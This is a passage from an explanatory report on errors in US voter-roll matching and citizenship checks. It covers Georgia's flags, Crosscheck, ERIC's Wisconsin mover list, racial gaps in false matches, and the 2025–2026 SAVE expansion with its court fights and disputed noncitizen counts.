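Far fewer people had citizenship flags than identity flags, but the evidence that the citizenship flags were wrong is much stronger. In January 2020, 3,073 people had one, of whom 31.6% were Black, 23.2% Asian or Pacific Islander, 20.9% Hispanic and 13.0% white. By November 2021, 1,323 of the 3,073, or 43.1%, had become active voters. Mayer called this the error rate, although he didn't know how many of the remaining 1,750 were citizens.

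The state then used SAVE, the federal immigration and citizenship lookup, to check the people whose registrations were pending over citizenship, and confirmed that 63% were citizens. SAVE failed to confirm the citizenship of the other 37%, but they were not necessarily noncitizens. At least 63% of the flags were therefore wrong, mostly because the information was out of date. A license record that correctly listed someone as a noncitizen in 2012 could be false by 2018 if that person had since naturalized.

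This time some witnesses had not voted. Benjamin Ansa said he didn't have time to provide the documents before the 2016 election. Rosa Hamalainen had hers ready but gave up after an official told her it was too late for that year's election, even if she faxed them the same day. A third voter, Ozgunes, proved her citizenship more than once, but the database still listed her as a noncitizen, and her county failed to give her a provisional ballot. Two others voted after sending an email or showing naturalization papers at the polls.

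Naturalization cannot explain every case. Kia Carter was born in Virginia and had voted in Georgia since she was eighteen, according to a brief by Fair Fight Action (2021), but in 2018 poll workers told her that she was not a citizen.

Jones agreed that the check put a special burden on naturalized citizens but considered that burden limited. He reasoned that Ansa and Hamalainen had chosen not to vote, and that the county was responsible for what happened to Ozgunes. The check flagged about 0.67% of Georgia's naturalized citizens, and the 63% is the share of those people it flagged wrongly.

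The plaintiffs had asked Jones to order the state to use SAVE before holding up an application. He declined because officials testified that they were already introducing it. A Georgia regulation adopted in 2010 had required this check, but the state did not get federal permission to use SAVE for voter registration until August 2020. During those ten years, Georgia relied on license records that it knew could be out of date.

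The coalition's case continued until 2024, when a federal judge ruled for the state and dismissed it.

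## Which groups are wrongly flagged more often

Crosscheck and Georgia's rule compared names, dates and numbers but did not use race. Their errors could still fall more heavily on some groups, because members of those groups more often share a surname, move or have names that offices write in several ways. It is easy to find that a group is overrepresented on a list of flagged voters, but much harder to show that the check made more mistakes about that group, and few researchers have had the data to do so.

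### Common names and false matches

The U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026) reports that 14.2% of Hispanic people have one of the ten most common surnames in their group, compared with 4.4% of white people.

The difference in coincidental matches is larger than the difference in these percentages, because both people in a pair must have the name. If the ten names are equally common, the probability that two people picked at random share a top-ten surname is about 1 in 500 for Hispanic people (10 × 0.0142²) and about 1 in 5,200 for white people (10 × 0.0044²). A voter's risk also depends on how many other people there are to match. The United States has about three times as many white people as Hispanic people, which reduces the tenfold difference to a little over threefold.

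This rough calculation covers only ten surnames in each group and leaves out matches between groups. Johnson and Williams are common surnames among both Black and white Americans, so a Black voter named James Johnson can be falsely matched with white voters too. A false match under Crosscheck also required the same first name and birthdate.

Men should be more exposed to false matches than women. About 16% of men have one of the ten most common male first names, while just under 8% of women have one of the ten most common female names. Two men are therefore about four times as likely as two women to share one of those names.

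### Names that offices write differently

False non-matches affect people whose names vary between records. Many Hispanic people use two surnames, one from each parent. A voter named María López Hernández might write both on her registration form, while the license office files her under "Hernandez" and treats "Lopez" as a middle name. Names from other alphabets can have several English spellings, so a Korean voter might be "Lee" in one database and "Yi" in another. Fuzzy matching would allow for a typing error but probably not for the difference between "Lee" and "Yi".

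Marriage has a similar effect on women who change their surnames. *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error* (2025) assumes that about 80% of women take their spouse's name, which makes a surname less reliable for identifying them. It also assumes that Hispanic people's records are harder to link because offices and software are geared to English names. These assumptions are plausible for a simulation, but the paper did not measure either effect on real records.

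Crosscheck did not match a woman's old and new registrations if she moved and changed her surname. Women's first names are also more varied than men's, so the lists probably contained more men than women.

Georgia's rule, by contrast, more often flagged people whose names are recorded in different ways. Some accounts exaggerate its reach. *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, a review of record-matching methods, wrongly attributes about 670,000 cancelled registrations in 2017 to exact matching. The rule applied to new applications, and the state had cancelled only about 35,000 of those in the three years to July 2016.

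### Outdated citizenship records

Georgia's wrong citizenship flags come mainly from outdated records, which can affect anyone who has naturalized. More than 7.9 million people naturalized in the last decade, according to *The 'SAVE' Tool Could Disenfranchise U.S. Citizens* (Swift and Huang, 2025), published by the advocacy group Protect Democracy.

People can also become citizens as children, through a parent's naturalization or through adoption. North Carolina election officials warned in a 2017 audit that the federal database could show such people as noncitizens. Comparing more fields would not prevent these errors, because the name, birthdate and number are already correct. The errors mainly affect immigrants and their children, since most people born in the United States have no old noncitizen record.

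### Unequal error rates and unequal numbers

A group can be overrepresented on a list of flagged people because the check makes more mistakes about its members, or because more of its members go through the check. In Georgia, about 70% of the applicants who failed the match were Black, partly because Black applicants used paper forms more often. Suppose 1,000 Black applicants and 200 white applicants file paper forms, and the software wrongly fails 10% of each group. It would stop 100 Black applicants and 20 white ones.

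The rule would still have a disparate effect, burdening one group more heavily than others. Better matching software alone would not remove the disparity in this example. The state would also have to make online or license-office registration equally available, or stop penalizing paper applicants for a mismatch.

A list of people who have moved can be correct and still include a larger share of one group than another. Between September 2016 and May 2018, minority voters in 90 of North Carolina's 100 counties were more likely than white voters to lose their registrations. Minority voters also move more often, so the difference doesn't show how many removals were mistakes. To find that out, researchers need to know which flagged people had not moved.

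### Wisconsin's suspected movers

In October 2017, ERIC sent Wisconsin a list of 341,855 registered voters who seemed to have moved, based on driver and vehicle records, other member states' data and postal change-of-address requests. The Wisconsin Elections Commission mailed postcards to everyone on the list. 6,153 people replied to confirm their address, and the state removed the other 335,702 from the roll. The state could skip the usual waiting period because it is exempt from the NVRA.

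Some of those voters then came to vote in the February 2018 primary. The commission reactivated 12,133 registrations because it doubted the data. For the rest of that year's elections, it also gave polling places separate poll books listing the remaining suspected movers. People in those books could vote after signing to certify that they still lived at the old address.

Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021), in *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors*, used poll books to measure ERIC's mistakes. ERIC forbids its members to disclose its lists, but Wisconsin law makes poll books public. The researchers requested poll books from the state's 20 largest municipalities, 31 of the next 124 and 86 of the 1,713 smallest, and weighted the results to represent the whole state. They extracted registration numbers from scanned pages and looked them up in voter files from before and after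 the 2018 elections.

Of the 60,145 suspected movers in the sample, 15,340 voted at a new address and 1,695 voted at the address that ERIC had flagged as out of date. Weighted to the whole state, an estimated 9,015 of 259,650 suspected movers, or 3.5%, voted at the flagged address, with a standard error of half a percentage point. Including about 730 more people who had registered again at the same address under a new registration number raises the figure to about 4%.

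The true error rate must be higher, because people who stayed put but didn't vote left no evidence. The estimate also leaves out the 12,133 registrations that the commission had already reactivated. If all of those voters had stayed put, ERIC would have been wrong about at least 1 in 15 of the people who hadn't confirmed their address. Among suspected movers who voted somewhere in Wisconsin, 9% did so at the flagged address. Huber and colleagues think 9% is probably too high for the whole list, because votes cast at new addresses are harder to trace.

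Wisconsin does not record voters' race, so the researchers estimated it from each voter's surname and the racial makeup of their neighborhood. About 2.7% of white suspected movers and 6.5% of minority suspected movers voted at the flagged address. The table gives estimates from a second model, which separates minority voters into several groups.

| Estimated group | Voted at the flagged address, among all suspected movers | Voted at the flagged address, among those who voted |
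|---|---|---|
| White | 2.8% | 9.8% |
| Black | 8.1% | 21.5% |
| Hispanic | 5.5% | 18.3% |
| Asian | 2.6% | 11.2% |

The last column compares only people who voted, to account for differences in turnout. If one group had higher turnout, more of its wrongly flagged members would be discovered when they voted, even if ERIC was equally accurate for every group. Black and Hispanic voters still had much higher error rates, but the difference between Asian and white voters was not statistically significant.

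Huber and colleagues had expected apartment buildings and large households to explain much of the gap, because two databases might write an apartment's address differently, and a relative with a similar name who moves out might be mistaken for the voter. Adjusting for these factors barely changed the result, and people in multi-unit buildings were slightly less likely to be among the errors. Comparing voters within the same municipality reduced the gap by about a third. The researchers suspect that frequent moves explain much of the rest, since someone who moves away and then returns has a recent record at an address they have left. They had no moving histories to test this.

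Estimated race is another source of uncertainty. Someone who lives in a mostly Black neighborhood gets a higher estimated probability of being Black, so the method may partly measure differences between neighborhoods. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) tested the method on voters in North Carolina and Florida and found that predictions were much less precise for people with uncommon surnames missing from the 2020 census surname file, which covers about 90% of the population.

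These rates imply that about a fifth of the suspected movers belonged to minority groups, and that those groups made up about 39% of the people who voted at a flagged address. Most of the wrongly flagged voters were therefore white, although a minority voter on the list was more than twice as likely as a white voter to have been wrongly flagged.

Huber and colleagues did not suggest that officials had targeted minority voters. They also supported continued use of ERIC, because most of the people it flagged had moved. The Guardian's *Rightwing group nearly forced Wisconsin to purge thousands of eligible voters* found a similar pattern in a later Wisconsin list: more voters were flagged, and more were flagged wrongly, in non-white and low-income zip codes. That analysis compared places, so it is weaker evidence of which individual voters were at risk.

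### Palast's claim about Crosscheck

In August 2016, the journalist Greg Palast reported that Crosscheck's lists included one in six Hispanic, one in seven Asian American and one in nine Black voters in the participating states. His Rolling Stone article, *The GOP's Stealth War Against Voters*, used lists from Georgia, Virginia and Washington with more than a million matches. Mark Swedlund, a database consultant, analyzed the lists and found that names common among Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans predominated.

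Palast had published different figures from the same three states' lists two years earlier, in Al Jazeera America's *Jim Crow Returns*.

| Group | Share on the lists, 2014 article | Share on the lists, 2016 article |
|---|---|---|
| Black voters | 1 in 7 | 1 in 9 |
| Hispanic voters | 1 in 8 | 1 in 6 |
| Asian American voters | 1 in 8 | 1 in 7 |
| White voters | 1 in 11 | Not given |

Neither article explains how Palast calculated the shares or why they changed. The 2016 article also gives no figure for white voters, so it isn't enough on its own to establish a disparity. In the 2014 figures, Black voters were about 1.6 times as likely as white voters to be on a list.

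The 2014 shares look too high for every group. Al Jazeera America reported a total of 6,951,484 names among roughly 110 million voter records, an average of about 1 in 16, but the lowest rate for any group in the table is 1 in 11. The total probably counts each match twice, once for each state's list. In 2013, Kobach told election officials that Crosscheck had found 697,537 potential duplicates among 15 states, half of the 1.4 million reported for the 2012 comparison. If Palast counted both names in every match but divided by only one state's voters, the average would double to about 1 in 8, close to the published shares. This is a guess about his method, but an unexplained doubling would matter more than any of the differences between groups.

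Surnames are weak evidence of race for many Black voters. In the 2000 census, only 53% of people named Jackson were Black. Crosscheck matched voters on birthdate as well as first and last name, not on names alone as Al Jazeera America suggested. When Pettigrew and Komisarchik matched a national voter file on name and birth year, 36% of voters matched somebody else, so a rule that ignored birthdates would have produced far longer lists than Crosscheck's.

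Even if Palast's shares were accurate, they would include people who really were registered in two states. On Iowa's 2012 list, about three-quarters of the pairs with known SSN4s were real duplicates. If minority voters move between states more often, they would be overrepresented even on a list with no false matches. Measuring the racial gap in false matches would require comparing SSN4s separately for each racial group. The surname statistics make such a gap likely, especially for Hispanic voters, but Palast's figures don't measure its size.

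Palast's claims about removals have less support. His Rolling Stone article says Virginia removed 41,637 people on a list dated January 2014. Virginia had made those removals by December 26, 2013, using the previous year's list and only after its election board had checked the last four digits of Social Security numbers. The article applied Virginia's removal rate of about 13% to 7.2 million names nationwide and concluded that almost a million people would have their right to vote challenged. Palast's website, in *Rolling Stone expose* (2016), presented this projection as a "purge of a million minority voters". A later article in Black Agenda Report said about 1.1 million people had already lost their registrations or become inactive.

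Unlike Virginia, Washington, one of the three states whose lists Palast used, decided not to use its matches. In the web page *Palast's 2016 conspiracy theory re CrossCheck*, a critic accepts Palast's removal figures for the sake of argument and calculates that the removals still could not have changed the result of the 2016 presidential election.

Palast's reporting contains good evidence of individual false matches. The lists paired Donald Alexander Webster Jr. of Dayton, Ohio, with a Donald Eugene Webster in a Virginia city that the Ohio man said he had never visited. Joseph Naylor, a Georgia voter in his sixties, said he had to file a sworn statement that he had not voted in both Georgia and Louisiana. These cases show that matches could burden voters, but a few interviews can't establish how often this happened in each group.

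Differences in how often groups are flagged don't establish intent. Swedlund called the outcome discriminatory but told Rolling Stone, "I can't tell you what the intent was." Proving intent would require evidence of why officials chose the rule, such as whether they expected minority voters to be wrongly flagged more often when Crosscheck stopped requiring middle names to match.

### Error gaps in record-linkage software

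Hospitals and researchers can measure matching errors more easily because they can check the results by hand. Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, studied a common method called Fellegi-Sunter linkage. For each pair of records, the software adds to a score when a field agrees and subtracts when it disagrees, giving more weight to more informative fields. It links the records if the total is high enough.

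Two people reviewed each of 62,000 pairs of records from four Indiana databases, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers then calculated the software's sensitivity, the share of true matches it found. Only two of the databases, a patient network and a newborn screening program, included race. The paper's abstract gives a sensitivity of 0.85 to 0.99 across racial groups, but the main text gives 0.58 to 0.99. The 0.58 is inconsistent with the paper's F1-scores, a combined measure of accuracy, which never fell below 0.85 for any racial group. A sensitivity of 0.58 would cap the F1-score at about 0.73.

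The software was less accurate for newborns than for patients in the main network among Black, white and Asian people alike, so accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the database. The study is weaker as a measure of racial gaps because 62% of the network's records did not give a race, and the researchers assigned a pair to a racial group only if both records agreed. The comparison therefore left out people with incomplete or conflicting records, who may be the hardest to match. It also included only 30 Native American pairs from the patient network.

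*Improving our understanding of the social determinants of mental health* (2024) describes a much larger linkage in England, which matched 220,864 mental health records to the 2011 census, or 50.4% of the records in its dataset. Match rates were lowest for young adults, people in deprived areas and ethnic minorities. Some of the missing links were probably false non-matches, but others may have occurred because the person never filled in a census form. The lower match rates mean these groups were harder to link, but they don't measure how often the software was wrong about them. Measuring that would require records whose correct matches are known.

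Matching software that uses machine learning can still confuse people with common names. *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system* (2026) tested software that learns matching rules from examples, using patient records from two Los Angeles hospital systems. Reviewers read the charts of 1,173 matched pairs. The false matches included strangers with similar common names and the same birthdate, as well as twins. Because the sample contained only matched pairs, the reviewers could not identify people whom the software had failed to link.

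Neural networks, another kind of machine learning, score each pair of records from 0 to 1, and an agency decides how high the score must be to count as a match. That threshold can affect groups differently. If true matches usually score 0.9 in one group and 0.7 in another, a threshold of 0.5 would find most matches in both groups, but a threshold of 0.8 would miss most of the second group's.

Moslemi and Milani (2024), in *Reducing Biases in Record Matching Through Scores Calibration*, found this kind of hidden gap in several neural matchers. In one example, software looked for duplicate records of academic papers. Its overall accuracy score was 93.3% for papers by women and 93.9% for the rest, but at middle thresholds it found noticeably different shares of the true matches. Their proposed measure of bias adds up the gap between groups across all thresholds from 0 to 1:

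bias = ∫₀¹ |rate for group A − rate for group B| dθ

Here θ is the threshold and the rate can be, for example, the share of true matches found. The researchers adjusted the scores to make the two groups' distributions more alike, which reduced the gap with little loss of accuracy. An agency would have to know each person's group to make that adjustment, and Wisconsin's election officials did not. The experiment shows that a single accuracy test can hide a gap between groups. It does not show that women's registrations are at greater risk, because academic papers are very different from voter records.

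Language models, the technology behind chatbots, may also treat names unequally because they process text in pieces called tokens, and a familiar name may be one token while a rarer name is split into several. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) found that models represented some first names better than others, even when the names had similar social associations. The paper did not test record matching, so this is a possible cause of matching errors, not a measurement of them. No published test yet seems to have used pairs of records with known answers to compare language models' false matches and false non-matches by ethnic group.

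## Checking voters' citizenship with SAVE, 2025 and 2026

Georgia wrongly flagged naturalized citizens because its license records were out of date. SAVE, the federal lookup Georgia later used to recheck those flags, draws on federal citizenship records, so it should make fewer mistakes. In 2025 the Trump administration rebuilt SAVE so that states could check their whole voter rolls. The new version flags very few people as possible noncitizens, but in the best study so far, more than a fifth of the people it flagged turned out to be citizens.

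### What changed in 2025

U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs SAVE. The government created it in 1987 so that benefit offices could check whether applicants' immigration status made them eligible. Election offices could use it too, but few did. *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026), an article on their research for the Bipartisan Policy Center, lists the obstacles and describes what USCIS did about them.

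| | Before 2025 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to election offices | A fee for each search | Free |
| Records per search | One person | Thousands in one upload |
| Number needed | An immigration number issued by the department | A Social Security number, or only the SSN4 |
| Data available | Immigration records | Immigration, Social Security and State Department records |

The switch to Social Security numbers was probably the most important change. Election offices rarely have a voter's immigration number, but the Help America Vote Act requires them to ask applicants for a driver's license number or the last four digits of a Social Security number. The Social Security data also let SAVE confirm the citizenship of people born in the United States, most of whom have no immigration file.

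In an executive order of March 25, 2025, President Trump directed the Department of Homeland Security to give states free access to federal citizenship data, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?*. USCIS had 30 days to comply. David Jennings, a senior USCIS official, later told activists on a video call that the agency had tested and released the new tool in two weeks, according to a February 2026 investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. Brian Broderick, who leads the division that runs SAVE, denied that the work was reckless or untested.

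Texas had uploaded its entire roll of more than 18 million voters to SAVE by September 2025. By June 2026, states had used the expanded system to check more than 67 million registered voters, according to Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid to revive DHS*.

### One record's path through the check

Suppose a woman named Ana Pereira moved from Brazil to Texas in 2008, got a Social Security number that year and became a U.S. citizen in 2017. The Social Security Administration correctly recorded her as a noncitizen when it issued the number. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the agency has historically relied on people to report a change of citizenship in person, and Ana never reported that she had become a citizen.

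In 2025 Texas uploads Ana's name, birthdate and the last four digits of her Social Security number. SAVE finds a Social Security record that matches all three, but its old citizenship entry lists her as a noncitizen, so SAVE checks other databases. A passport application might settle the matter, but she has never applied for one. Her naturalization record is in the Department of Homeland Security's files, under an immigration number that Texas doesn't have. In late 2025, a USCIS official told Missouri that SAVE could not search those files without the number, that it could not always find the number, and that improvements might take until March 2026. USCIS says its staff manually check any flagged person who claims to be a citizen before the result goes to the state. If they also miss the naturalization record, Texas includes Ana on a list of potential noncitizens that it sends to her county.

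Passport data changed SAVE's results for some voters. SAVE listed one voter as a noncitizen in October 2025 and as a citizen a few weeks later, and Missouri's election integrity director asked USCIS why. The department had obtained the passport data between the two searches.

The software matches Ana to the correct Social Security record but flags her because an entry there is out of date. The mistake survives because SAVE doesn't connect that record with her newer immigration file. This second failure is in effect a false non-match, and better matching within the government could prevent it.

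SAVE is more reliable when it identifies someone as a citizen than when it identifies someone as a noncitizen, because people often become citizens and seldom stop being citizens. An old record that lists someone as a noncitizen may therefore be years out of date. Searches using the last four digits of a Social Security number could also confuse two people with the same name and birthdate, but the reported mistakes mostly involve people born abroad.

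The government denies that SAVE labels anyone a noncitizen in a search by Social Security number. Its lawyers told a court in *Reply in support of emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay* (2026) that such a search can return only that the person is a citizen, that the person is dead, or that the state needs more information. By that account, Texas and Missouri read too much into the third result. But USCIS itself referred to people flagged as noncitizens when it sent corrections to Missouri and four other states. Broderick told a conference that the agency refers such people to the department for possible criminal investigation, since falsely claiming citizenship when registering is a crime.

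### How many of the flags are wrong

The most careful estimate comes from a Bipartisan Policy Center report published on December 7, 2026. Friedman and his colleagues found that SAVE had flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked as possible noncitizens, and that 22% of those flagged were citizens, according to Stella's *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*. The 22% figure comes from four jurisdictions that had detailed data, so it may not hold for all 29 states with offices registered to use SAVE for voters.

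SAVE was wrong about one in five of the people it flagged as noncitizens, or about 1 in 25,000 of the voters it checked. *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) misreported this as at least one in five American voters. Crosscheck's "99% inaccurate" label came from the same kind of error, applying a rate for a small group to everyone.

The Center says the true share of citizens among the flagged is "likely higher" than 22%. Denton County, north of Dallas, shows how such a count can be too low. SAVE flagged 84 of the county's voters. Twelve proved that they were citizens. Another 14 had marked on their registration forms that they were not, but election workers had registered them anyway. Officials never established the status of the other 58. The share of wrong flags in Denton was therefore at least 14% and could in principle have been as high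 as 83%. Among the 26 people whose status was clear, it was 46%.

None of these percentages is a sound estimate for the other 58. A noncitizen may well ignore a letter asking for proof of citizenship, so those who didn't reply could be less likely to be citizens than those who did. But a citizen may have moved, overlooked the letter or lost the documents. Frank Phillips, the elections administrator, followed the state's instructions and removed everyone who missed the deadline, but his "gut feeling" was that most of them were citizens.

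SAVE had initially flagged 2,724 voters across Texas by October 2025, or 0.015% of the state's voters. One was a man named Nel, who was born in South Africa and had become a citizen as a teenager more than a decade earlier, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025). ProPublica and The Texas Tribune surveyed the 177 counties with flagged voters and got usable data from 97. In those counties, just over 5% of the flagged voters had turned out to be citizens by early 2026. Stella reports a later figure of more than 20%. The difference probably reflects how many cases counties had investigated, which is another reason to distrust a low early figure.

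Texas already held evidence that could have cleared some of these voters. The state's Department of Public Safety requires proof of citizenship from people who register while getting a driver's license. The secretary of state's office did not compare SAVE's results with the department's files before it sent out the lists, and did not tell counties to do so. When Potter County asked, it found proof on file for three of its nine flagged voters. Travis County, which includes Austin, found proof for 11 of 97.

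Missouri instead began by checking only about 6,000 voters whom it already had reason to suspect. SAVE initially flagged more than 1,200 people in just seven of the larger counties. Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, got a list of 74 names. The second was a man whom her staff had helped to register at his naturalization ceremony. In January 2026, the state sent out shorter lists based on newer data.

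| County | First list, November 2025 | Revised list, January 2026 | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boone | 74 | 33 | 55% |
| St. Louis County | 691 | 133 | 81% |

These rates are much worse than 22%, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Missouri checked only voters already suspected of being noncitizens, not the whole roll, and ran its first searches before SAVE had the passport data. Naturalized citizens were probably common among the 6,000, since an old noncitizen record is a likely reason for suspicion. The drop shows how unreliable the first version of the tool was for such voters, not how it performs now. The revised lists also weren't final, since Missouri still planned to ask the remaining people for proof of citizenship.

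### Ten million records and the agency's 98%

At the Center's rates, a check of ten million voters would flag 1,800 people. At least 396 would be citizens. The other 1,404 would be a mix of noncitizens and people whose status nobody had established.

SAVE is therefore far more accurate than the hypothetical 99%-accurate check, which would have flagged about 100,000 citizens among ten million voters. Its flags are still often wrong because noncitizens are so rare on the rolls. Even if all 1,404 were noncitizens, they would be about 1 voter in 7,100.

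Dividing 396 by ten million also understates the risk to naturalized voters, because the average includes people who face little risk. If 500,000 of the ten million voters were naturalized and all the wrong flags were theirs, about 1 in 1,260 of them would receive one. If 46% of flags were wrong, as among Denton County's resolved cases, the rate would be about 1 in 600.

USCIS's own accuracy figure looks worse but measures something different. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the agency had cut SAVE's target accuracy from 99% to 97%, and that actual accuracy fell from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025. The newspaper concluded that thousands of citizens were being flagged as noncitizens.

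The 98% is how often agency staff verified records correctly in manual reviews, so that conclusion doesn't follow from it. If SAVE wrongly flagged 2% of all voters, ten million checks would produce 200,000 wrong flags, more than a hundred times the 1,800 total flags that the Center's rate implies. The 2% can't be the share of flags that are wrong either, since that would be only 36 of the 1,800. The manual reviews may also include people who applied for benefits, and a reviewer who accurately reports an outdated entry might count as correct. Thousands of citizens may still have been wrongly flagged, since applying the Center's rates to all 67 million checked voters gives about 12,000 flags, of which about 2,650 would be wrong.

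### A first screen or the sole judge

Supporters of SAVE can point out that it confirms the citizenship of most voters without asking them for anything. A law that made everybody show a passport or birth certificate would burden far more people. SAVE also identifies registered voters who have died. In April 2026, Utah used it to audit more than two million records and found 27 noncitizens and 25 likely noncitizens, which is good evidence that very few noncitizens are registered there.

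States also lacked a good alternative. In 2019, Texas tried to find noncitizens with its own data and had to give up after misidentifying thousands of citizens. Lennon, who refused to cancel registrations based on SAVE results alone, said she would gladly use data that correctly identified noncitizens.

Some of the people SAVE flags are noncitizens who never meant to register. The Public Interest Legal Foundation (2025), a conservative legal group, told the department that SAVE had helped South Dakota correct a license-office error that automatically registered noncitizens. The foundation argued that this helps immigrants, who may not know that a clerk has sent their details to the voter roll. Denton County's 14 noncitizens fit that argument, because they had answered the citizenship question truthfully.

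Critics say the system puts naturalized citizens under suspicion for lawfully changing their status. Danielle Lang of the Campaign Legal Center told PolitiFact that the Social Security data would be "reliably stale". Sofia Minotti, an Argentine-born citizen in Denton County, stayed on the roll but felt singled out. Singh (2026) warned in *Watch Out for False Voter Fraud Claims Fueled by SAVE Program*, published by the Brennan Center, that misuse of the tool could also erode trust in elections. Raw totals are easy to misuse because an announcement of 2,724 potential noncitizens gets more attention than later corrections.

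Evidence from both sides is compatible with the Center's conclusion that SAVE is useful as an initial screen but "performs poorly" as the sole arbiter of citizenship. Friedman said its noncitizen results need careful vetting with other information. Broderick defended the tool but took a position close to Friedman's, saying that the state can move on if SAVE verifies someone and otherwise has to decide for itself.

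Missouri officials told counties to temporarily bar flagged voters from voting while the state was still checking SAVE's findings. About 70 county clerks, Republicans and Democrats, wrote to the speaker of the Missouri House that there were better ways to keep noncitizens off the rolls. The St. Louis election board followed its attorney's advice and changed nobody's status. When reporters asked Secretary of State Denny Hoskins whether barring voters before verifying the flags was a problem, he called it a "good point".

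Morse and colleagues noted in a 2025 Bipartisan Policy Center report that audits had found very few noncitizens on the rolls. By early 2026, seven states with about 35 million voters had reported roughly 4,200 flags, including mistaken ones. A state can afford to have staff check a few thousand cases by hand, so a wrong cancellation is hard to justify.

### The courts block and restore the new SAVE

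The League of Women Voters, its Virginia branch and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued over the changes in 2025. Texas joined the case as a defendant, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026).

On June 22, 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled for the plaintiffs without a trial and set aside the 2025 expansion. She found that the department and the Social Security Administration had violated several statutes by turning SAVE into a tool for mass voter verification. The plaintiffs' brief, published by the watchdog group CREW (2026), quotes her finding that the agencies had used "citizenship data that they knew to be unreliable". She also criticized them for disregarding Americans' privacy rights, an objection that would apply even if the data were accurate.

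The government appealed, arguing that the plaintiffs had no standing, meaning no injury that entitled them to sue. The plaintiffs had relied on what Texas did to four voters, but the government said that SAVE only reports what is in the records, so any harm came from Texas. Kansas had defended Crosscheck in much the same way, as a source of leads that states were free to check.

On September 4, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend Sooknanan's ruling in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). The majority pointed to two naturalized citizens whose Social Security records still listed them as noncitizens, Democracy Docket reported. The judges reasoned that if a state ran those names through SAVE, officials might demand proof of citizenship or threaten the two voters' registrations. They also cited the department's warning about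 inaccurate Social Security data. The majority thus treated a wrong flag as a harm that the federal government helps to cause, even though a state acts on it.

Three weeks later, on September 25, the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three and let the administration use the expanded system while the appeal continues (CBS News, *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*). The order did not settle whether the 2025 changes were legal. The three dissenting justices argued that the majority had ignored real harms to voters (Stella, *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database*).

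### Moving the check to HAVV

The Bipartisan Policy Center thinks SAVE is too exposed to changes of president to be the country's permanent citizenship check. In a second report on December 7, it proposed that Congress add a citizenship check to HAVV, the Social Security Administration's service for verifying new voter registrations. The Center expects election officials to accept HAVV more readily than SAVE, and thinks HAVV could be more accurate after a few modifications.

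Those modifications would have to be substantial, given HAVV's record of failed matches. A citizenship check that used only Social Security records would also repeat SAVE's most common mistake, without the second check of passport and immigration data that clears some naturalized citizens. A law requiring the immigration service to report every new naturalization to the Social Security Administration would address the cause of the wrong flags, whether states used SAVE or HAVV.

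### The claim of 250,000 noncitizens in four states

On July 16, 2026, while Sooknanan's ruling was in force, the department announced that more than 250,000 noncitizens were registered to vote in four Democratic-led states. In its breakdown, it called them "potential" noncitizens and listed 190,832 in California, 35,152 in New Jersey, 15,903 in Nevada and 14,576 in Pennsylvania. The next day Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said without that qualification that the department had identified 250,000 noncitizens. In its letters to the states, the department had described a preliminary review and said there "may be as many as" the stated numbers, according to Sherman and Jacobson (2026), in *Fact-checking the Trump administration’s count of 250,000 noncitizens on the voter rolls*.

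The count did not come from SAVE, which none of the four states had used. The department did not explain its method, even when PolitiFact asked. David Becker, who runs the Center for Election Innovation & Research, said a White House official had described a comparison with commercial data. Becker warned that such data lacks the driver's license and Social Security numbers needed to match people reliably, so the comparison would produce many false matches.

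This would repeat Crosscheck's error in a setting where it does more damage. Suppose 2,000 voters in a state are named Maria Rodriguez, and a commercial file lists 1,000 noncitizens with that name. If their birthdates are spread evenly over 82 years, about 67 pairs will share a full birthdate by coincidence. If the file gives only a birth year, nearly all 2,000 voters will match someone in it. The department hasn't revealed which fields it compared, so outsiders can't calculate how many of the 250,000 are coincidences.

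The count's size is itself a reason to doubt it. California has more than 23 million registered voters, so 190,832 is about 0.8% of them. In Texas, which also has many immigrants, SAVE flagged 0.015% of registered voters, and that was before anyone had removed its mistakes. For both numbers to be right, California's rate of registered noncitizens would have to be more than 50 times Texas's. Differences in how the two states register people could explain some of that gap, but hardly all of it.

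Florida's experience in 2012 is the best-known warning. The state began with a list of about 180,000 potential noncitizens, which officials cut to about 2,600 names, then 198 and finally 85, fewer than 1 in 2,000 of the original. The first version included a Second World War veteran born in Brooklyn.

Iowa's list shrank less. In 2025, the state reduced an initial estimate of more than 2,100 noncitizens to 277, or about 13%. Applying Florida's ratio to the department's four-state total would leave about 120 noncitizens, and applying Iowa's would leave about 34,000. That range is too wide for a forecast, but even if all 34,000 lived in California, they would be less than 0.2% of its voters.

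Of the 277 registered noncitizens Iowa confirmed, 35 had cast a ballot that counted in the 2024 general election. The department did not say how many of its 250,000 had ever voted.

Federal investigators were already finding it hard to turn leads into cases. In March 2026, the second-ranking federal prosecutor in Minnesota told Washington that his office had subpoenaed records on about 130 people and received one referral for prosecution (Fifield, *Inside Trump's Failed Hunt For Noncitizen Voters*, ProPublica, 2026). He also called the investigation disorganized, so the single referral doesn't prove that the other leads were false.

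State officials did not accept the July numbers. Nevada's secretary of state called them "wildly speculative" and said the department had shared nothing to support them. Pennsylvania's secretary of state promised to review any evidence the department sent.

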